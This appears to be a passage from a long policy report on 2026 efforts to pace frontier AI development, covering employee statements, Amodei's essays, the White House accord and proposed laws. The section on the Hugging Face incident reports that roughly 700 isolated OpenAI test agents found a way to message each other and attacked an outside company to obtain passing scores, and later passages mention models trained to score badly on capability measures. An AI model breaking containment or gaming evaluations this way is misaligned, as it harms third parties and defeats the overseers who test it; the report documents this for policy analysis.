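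The other assumption was that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, so their draft lets people keep running those models and mainly restricts training. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had its automated research intern and Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. People still directed the research, so the assumption partly held. But if a treaty stopped all large training runs and let companies use their best models freely, they could still use those models to look for better algorithms.

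A model's use is much harder to control than its training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of one of the leading published models, which take up about a terabyte. If that model could do useful AI research, its owner could continue prohibited work there, and inspectors who track human researchers would miss it. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

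The draft is therefore probably no longer sufficient. A revised version would need to require monitoring of what models do as well as what companies train, and perhaps lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. This is more feasible while the models best able to do research are still in a few companies' data centres, where inspectors could check each job or allow only approved models to run. Once someone publishes or steals the weights of such a model, governments would have to find every small cluster that could run it.

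Barnett still thinks governments can keep the option of restraint open if they act soon. He lists 15 developments that could remove that option and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The list also includes smuggling and the spread of chips, but he thinks governments could undo some of that damage with enough effort. He warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return.

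## Staff at the AI companies ask for a way to slow down, July to September 2026

MIRI's researchers want governments to prepare ways to restrain AI development before they need them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together.

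The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Their statement sets no date, compute limit or level of danger that would trigger a slowdown, and it leaves open who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later. Some news coverage misreported the statement. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly suggests in its title that they want one now, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) attributes recommendations on safety research to them that are not in their text.

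The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter's wording was deliberately mild. People could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing a particular view of how bad the danger was. "Pace" also sounded less drastic than "pause" or "shutdown". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was progress but too soft. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, and he saw little use in "security measures" against a superintelligence that could improve itself. The blogger preferred Soares's sentence but thought that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

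### Who signed, and how many

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its first day, and 267, almost a quarter, did not give their names publicly. This makes verification important, especially since pranksters added false names to the 2023 letter. Le360 describes the signers as "verified" but doesn't explain how anyone checked them. The organisers collected some real names that they didn't print. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he signed with his real name and that the organisers decided his pseudonym was cooler.

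The count rose to 1,224 the next day and 1,273 on 30 July. By 2 August it had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and the new names included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company. About 86 percent of those who had signed by 2 August were on the list on the first day, so the organisers had probably gathered most of the signatures before they published anything. The count grew more slowly after the first day, whereas in a cascade like Granovetter's it should have grown faster once every employee could see how many colleagues had signed. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most of the people willing to sign.

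On the evening of 28 July, AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by dividing the number of signers on the website by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The table gives his figures, as quoted by thezvi, and adds the number of signers that would make up 25 percent of staff.

| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Signers needed for 25 percent |
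|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 1,392 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 2,619 |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2,555 |

The denominators are rough. LinkedIn's figures depend on people keeping their own profiles up to date, and they include sales staff and recruiters as well as researchers. In the Google row, the denominator appears to cover only DeepMind, but some of the signers work elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business. Google's signers would make up 0.1 percent of the parent company's whole workforce of about 200,000.

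Counting only technical staff would raise the shares. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in total. If all 1,095 people in the table were technical, they would make up 22 percent of that group, compared with the 4 percent Trask calculated for the three companies together. The real figure is lower because the signers include recruiters and account executives, and the companies have kept hiring.

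The signers went back to the same work the next day, so even a share close to 25 percent would not match the committed minority that tipped groups in the laboratory. A comparably committed researcher would refuse to work on more capable models until the other companies slow down, and none of the 70 comments that signers posted on the first day includes that promise. But a small share that includes several chief scientists may have more influence than its size suggests, because each can redirect hundreds of people, while every participant in the experiment counted equally.

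Signing was also less risky than it had been for the Google staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018. Those staff, about 5 percent of the parent company's workforce, were criticising their employer. At Anthropic, the chief executive had signed the statement and the company endorsed it, yet nine in ten employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have heard about it in time.

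### What the signers thought they were endorsing

The comments differ widely on when to slow down. David Clyde, who works on OpenAI's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the present pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world might never need. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought people might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis.

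They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and called for immediate binding regulation. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI offered "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he distrusted what governments might do with AI and worried that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines argued that many proposals for a pause would give too few people control of AI.

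On China, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown an interest in working together on safety and that people should take up the offer.

Some signers meant different things by slowing down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not reducing the pace of research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation partly to work out what the ability to pace AI would involve.

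The 6 percent of signers who commented may hold stronger views than the rest, so their comments don't show how common each opinion was. They do show that signing didn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown. If the US government built the tools tomorrow, Hadfield would presumably want to leave them unused for now, while Clyde would want to use them at once.

This limits the common knowledge that the statement created. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that all the others also think AI must slow down. But the signatures showed everyone only that many colleagues wanted the option to slow down. An employee who read the list would still not know whether any of the signers expected her to act differently.

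### Why it happened in July 2026

Campaigners and writers had argued for years that AI was moving too fast, but it's unclear whether their arguments led to the statement, because three other things could have produced it. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, AI was visibly speeding up AI research, and the companies had their own reasons to want such a statement.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, a week before the statement appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test. The agents found a way to exchange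 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

The investigation was mostly limited to a single week. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact private information. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

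The incident frightened people at the companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. But both companies had floated the idea of a slowdown weeks earlier, so the incident can't explain the origin of the request. Anthropic called for a coordinated way to suspend frontier development on 4 June. Four days later OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports.

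The signers also did not know in July how large the attack had been. Until METR published its findings, people believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Only one of the 70 first-day comments mentions the attack, and its writer works at Meta. OpenAI's staff may have been reluctant to bring up an incident that embarrassed their employer, and some people may have written their comments before the news broke. The incident probably added signatures and made executives more willing to endorse the statement, but most signers were motivated by other concerns.

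Far more of the staff wrote about the speed of progress. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier and now gave high-level instructions to Claude, which ran the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI can do and still found the recent pace shocking. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the AI companies argue about whether AI will advance itself beyond their control in two years or four, while outsiders suspect the companies of exaggerating for publicity.

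This explains the timing better than years of argument do. The median researcher's estimate of the danger did not rise between 2016 and 2023, so the arguments were not steadily persuading researchers. Several prominent signers had been worried for a long time. Carlsmith's comment was just a link to the essay he had published in March. Rohin Shah, who had warned that slowing AI would let unused compute pile up, also signed. He could have done so without changing his mind, because the request was only for the option to slow down.

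Signing was easy because the statement served the companies' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, though in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) he credits OpenAI's researchers. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing a request to the government, and a rule that slowed everyone would protect whoever was ahead. Six days before the statement appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as having similar prescriptions for federal regulation. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a cheaper alternative to the companies' products. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed, including that the companies wanted to capture their regulators and that they were asking Washington to stop work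 they could stop themselves.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of the signatures, though. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an argument for giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement anyway, as did about 60 other Meta employees. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his own company was making catastrophe more likely by racing, a comment Google would have left out if it had drafted its employees' comments.

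The best evidence that the arguments mattered is the difference between companies. Staff at OpenAI and Google could also watch AI take over parts of their work, but people at Anthropic were about three times as likely to sign as people at OpenAI and five times as likely as those in Trask's Google group. Anthropic's founders and early investors worried about AI from the start, and the company attracts staff who share that concern. On the second day, thezvi noted the absence of employees from xAI, Elon Musk's company, though Le360 mentions some a day later. Anthropic's staff also had the most encouragement from their leaders, which may also explain some of the difference. Still, someone who had never heard the arguments might have seen the same acceleration only as a great success.

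So cultural influence probably did contribute, mostly by shaping how staff interpreted what they saw. It had also changed what employees could respectably say. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI employees put their names to a warning that AI might escape human control. But their work on more powerful models continued. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

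A reader of the blogger's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's employees did to get Altman back in 2023, but that this letter was aimed at a government unlikely to hand important decisions to an international body. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, found such statements extremely useful because they give politicians cover to act. Both could be right, but the staff had chosen to address the party over which they had the least power. They may also lose their power over their own employers if AI continues to take over their work.

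### Leaving Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee, resigned in the second week of September and, in a post, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the post to late Tuesday, 8 September, though another report puts it a day earlier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers at the companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

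Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Executives at both companies replied to such criticism by arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. They conceded that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

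Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was not new, but it spread much further than earlier ones. Support from Hubinger and Marks may be part of the reason. A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that's harder when the head of alignment science agrees with him and still works there. All three had signed in July and thought the danger was real, but only Coxon left, which shows that believing in a danger may not lead someone to act on it.

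Leaving can be expensive, because people who resign from technology companies usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Staff who stay can reasonably argue that they do more good inside, but if every worried employee makes that argument, the companies will always have enough staff.

### Talking to outside evaluators

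Employees who stay and talk to outside evaluators take a different risk, because their company could dismiss them for what they say. Even if a safety researcher broke a reasonable rule protecting company information, dismissing her for what she told an evaluator may lead her colleagues to conclude that any contact with evaluators is dangerous.

A researcher with a problem to report will judge her risk by what happens to colleagues who talk to evaluators, not by the hundreds of people who safely signed a statement their employer endorsed. Because far fewer people talk to evaluators, a single dismissal could deter her. That would make pacing harder to check, because outsiders would have to rely partly on staff to learn how fast a company was developing AI.

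## Chief executives and governments respond, September to December 2026

Outside checks matter because AI companies have rewritten their promises to stop. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has kept competing.

Anthropic made a more exact promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as the first of its kind, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own rules on security and release. If a model became capable enough for a level whose rules Anthropic could not yet meet, the company would pause training until it could. More than 16 companies had promised safety plans of their own by the Paris AI summit of February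 2025.

Anthropic then loosened its policy in stages. The October 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without comparable ones, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model it protected at the third level, it dropped some of its own employees from the list of thieves that the level's security had to keep out. In February 2026 it gave up the promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

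Kaplan's reasoning matches the game between two companies, in which a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A written promise that the company can rewrite doesn't change this incentive. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The policy did lead Anthropic to put stricter protections on the model it released in May 2025. Anthropic also published each revision, so outsiders could see what had changed. But it retained the rules about release and dropped its promise to stop training, which would have been far harder to keep. A new promise therefore deserves more trust if it is easy to keep or if someone outside the company can enforce it.

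### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the same week as Coxon's resignation, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. He gave two reasons for pacing AI development: AI's growing part in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents in the attack behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He thought a more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

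Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This is a good argument about alignment research, and Grace had made a similar point about saving a limited delay for later. It is weaker when applied to politics, because laws, inspection methods and a register of chips take years to prepare and can be studied without a powerful model. Amodei himself counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

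His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order.

The first is to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to a company, similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. They would also help assess how a model was trained as well as the finished model. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

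In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic, which committed to it without waiting for others. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions but had kept the right to judge whether they applied. In September 2026 it promised to let others monitor it, but it hadn't yet committed to any particular pace of development.

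### How much time the second step could gain

Amodei accepts a limit on how far democracies can slow AI development by themselves. In a passage quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the extract in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

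If American companies have a nine-month lead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety research. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts three years, but the gain is still nine months. However much the Americans slow down, the most time they can gain before China catches up is the length of their lead.

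Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. By his own figures, the second step would gain at most one year, and only if the American lead over China is at its largest. To gain more, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or China would have to slow down too. The second step could gain somewhat more time if Chinese developers learn a lot by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them as well.

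### Four companies in nine hours

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. About an hour later, according to Berkowitz, Elon Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the open letter of 2023.

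These endorsements went further than anything the executives had said together. The extinction statement of May 2023 had given none of them a reason to expect the others to slow down. Now each had publicly accepted a slower pace and knew that the others had too, so the expectation that had been missing, in Bicchieri's terms, had begun to form.

The expectation was still weak, because nobody had named a speed, a date or a condition. Musk had written three words about it. Hassabis had endorsed a direction, and Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant. A chief executive reading his rivals' posts that evening would have learned that they liked the idea, but not what they planned to do next.

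Altman did attach the idea to a decision. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private avoids some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't necessarily leave a company with less money to spend on training. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

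The executives also had a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The prospect of a law seems to have helped change what chief executives were willing to say, whereas Grace had expected disapproval to change company policy first and the law later.

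### Sacks's dare

Late that night David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

The challenge is partly fair, because a company that asks for rules on everyone but gives up nothing in the meantime looks more like one that wants protection from competitors. But refusing to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove bad faith, because an executive in the game between two companies would sincerely want a binding rule and still refuse to go first.

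Sacks's dare has more force against the four companies together, because they had just said publicly that they agreed with each other. They could answer that competition law limits what rivals can promise each other. That limit doesn't apply to a company acting alone, and in November Anthropic partly met the challenge by delaying the training of its next model.

### The White House accord

President Trump responded to the calls for rules with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference the same day.

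The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, each of which checks the work below it:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
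3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

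The accord is therefore a norm, though one that a president has signed. Its commitments are at least specific. Outsiders can find out whether a company has a board committee or an outside auditor much more easily than they can tell whether it is pacing, so a company without one would stand out. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and neither did the companies' July 2023 promises to the White House.

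According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The upper layers would have to handle warnings like these. A board committee that heard one directly might have acted on it, but that would depend on the directors, who could lose their seats if they confronted a popular chief executive. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman was reinstated, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

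The signers interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as complete, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposed embedded evaluators. They are only partly similar, because an outside auditor may visit once a year and see what the company chooses to show, while an embedded evaluator would be there all the time.

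Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to write the change into law. If Congress agreed, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a bill to ban all AI. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

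### Who should set the pace?

Twelve days before the accord, Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, had objected to this kind of self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies for customers and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He also thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

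Karpf objects to Amodei's role in the decision. Anthropic was winning the race. It was beating OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to offer shares to investors while talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

A proposal can be right even if it benefits the person who makes it. But a rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve their existing order, and much depends on details such as which models count as frontier models and how long a delay lasts. Karpf's argument is a strong reason for someone other than the proposer to settle those details. By November Amodei partly agreed, at least in writing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that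 "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace, rather than governments or companies. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both. It would have no stake in Anthropic's share price or in beating China, but it would also have no inspectors or courts, so governments would have to agree to enforce the pace it chose.

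### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which moved from a plan for companies to an outline for legislation. The essay names five principles, and the table gives their content as Stanton reports it.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
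| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has |
| A speed limit | Prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps with a waiting period |
| Pacing | Moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry |

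The second principle would give the government the most power. Officials could block a model's commercial release, and also its training or internal use, which the voluntary scheme of June 2026 did not cover. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make such decisions secretly or arbitrarily. A government with this power could impose something close to a pause by blocking models one at a time.

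The fifth principle is the only one aimed directly at the industry's overall speed, and it would be the hardest to write into law. A regulator would need a measure of capability, an allowed rate of increase and a way to stop companies from training models to score badly on the measure.

Amodei doesn't want the federal law to replace tougher state laws in most areas, and he thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points. These positions make it harder to describe the plan as a bid for weak federal rules that would override stronger state ones, which is one form regulatory capture could take. They don't rebut the charge that new rules would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

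Amodei still rejects a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which is a looser condition than the one the company dropped in February. That earlier condition, from the 2023 policy, tied a pause to a model's test results and the state of the company's safeguards.

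### How the speed limit would work

To prevent full recursive self-improvement, Amodei suggests that a company wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters).

The company would presumably keep using its older models in the meantime, so a 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days. Suppose the next model would take six months to develop with the old model's help, or four months with the new one's. The new model makes the work go 1.5 times as fast, so on each day of waiting the company does only two-thirds of the work it could have done, which delays the next model by a third of a day. In general, if the new model speeds up the work by a factor of *r*, a wait of *w*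 days delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

The last column of the table covers a scenario with faster AI development, in which each model does most of the work of building its successor. Each generation of models then takes at least as long as the wait.

| Waiting period | Delay to the next model in the example | Most links in the chain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 26 |
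| 60 days | 20 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 4 |

At AI's current level of usefulness, Anthropic's own rule would delay its work only slightly, and even the longest proposed wait would add a quarter to the four months. If AI could build its successor within days, a 90-day wait would limit the process to about four generations a year. The speed limit would therefore do more to prevent a runaway process than to slow current progress.

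A waiting period would also be easy to evade without a good definition of "significantly" more capable. A company could release ten small improvements, none of them significantly more capable than the last, and never have to wait. Embedded evaluators might notice this, which is one reason for Amodei to include them in the same package. A waiting period also achieves little unless someone uses it to examine the model and has the power to extend it. His second principle would provide that power, while Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the company decide.

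### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees with much of the proposed law but not with the optimism behind it. Amodei writes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that careful operation and moderate caution are enough, because no other belief would justify Anthropic's strategy.

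Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. He doubts this will stay true, and he considers the industry's best current standard, Anthropic's, "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that brought every company up to that standard would still leave the main danger in place. Both men agree that today's models are mostly manageable, so evidence from those models can't settle their disagreement, which is about superintelligence.

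### Recruits as messengers

Amodei's second essay also argues that job candidates help spread good practice between AI companies. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei says he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly.

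This is cultural influence working through the labour market, and it fits Belfield's explanation of why staff had power over their employers. It can work even if only a minority of recruits mention the same thing, provided enough of them have scarce skills. But the only evidence for it here is the word of the head of the company that benefits. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much recruits care, which might help campaigners until the rivals find out.

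The mechanism probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. A company that slows down offers recruits less exciting work and less valuable shares, and some people who want slower AI development will not apply to an AI company at all.

Amodei also admits that while a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is pulling others into two races at once, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company can also influence others from second place, though less strongly, so the case for staying ahead depends on how much weaker that influence would be, which nobody has measured.

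### Congress

Amodei's five principles had no prospect of becoming law soon. Stanton reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled because Republicans followed Trump in opposing new rules. The November elections gave Democrats control of the House and Senate from January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, said that AI would be a top priority and that the party was working on comprehensive legislation.

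Stanton interviewed two professors who disagree about the prospects. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes, and thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so it would need many Republican votes. In September, Amodei had put the danger of an internet takeover 6 to 12 months away, or between March and September 2027, and Congress could easily take longer than that to act.

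The second essay got a mixed reception. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly response outside Anthropic. Investors seemed untroubled, and according to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay was published. Investors may have thought that the voluntary measures would cost little or that a law would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, but the shares may have risen for unrelated reasons.

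### China and the United Nations

Sacks and others responded to the first essay with the familiar objection that China would catch up. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

In reply, Amodei proposes slowing down at home while making it harder for China to advance. Stanton reports that Amodei wants strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures work, they lengthen the American lead, which increases the time democracies can gain by slowing down.

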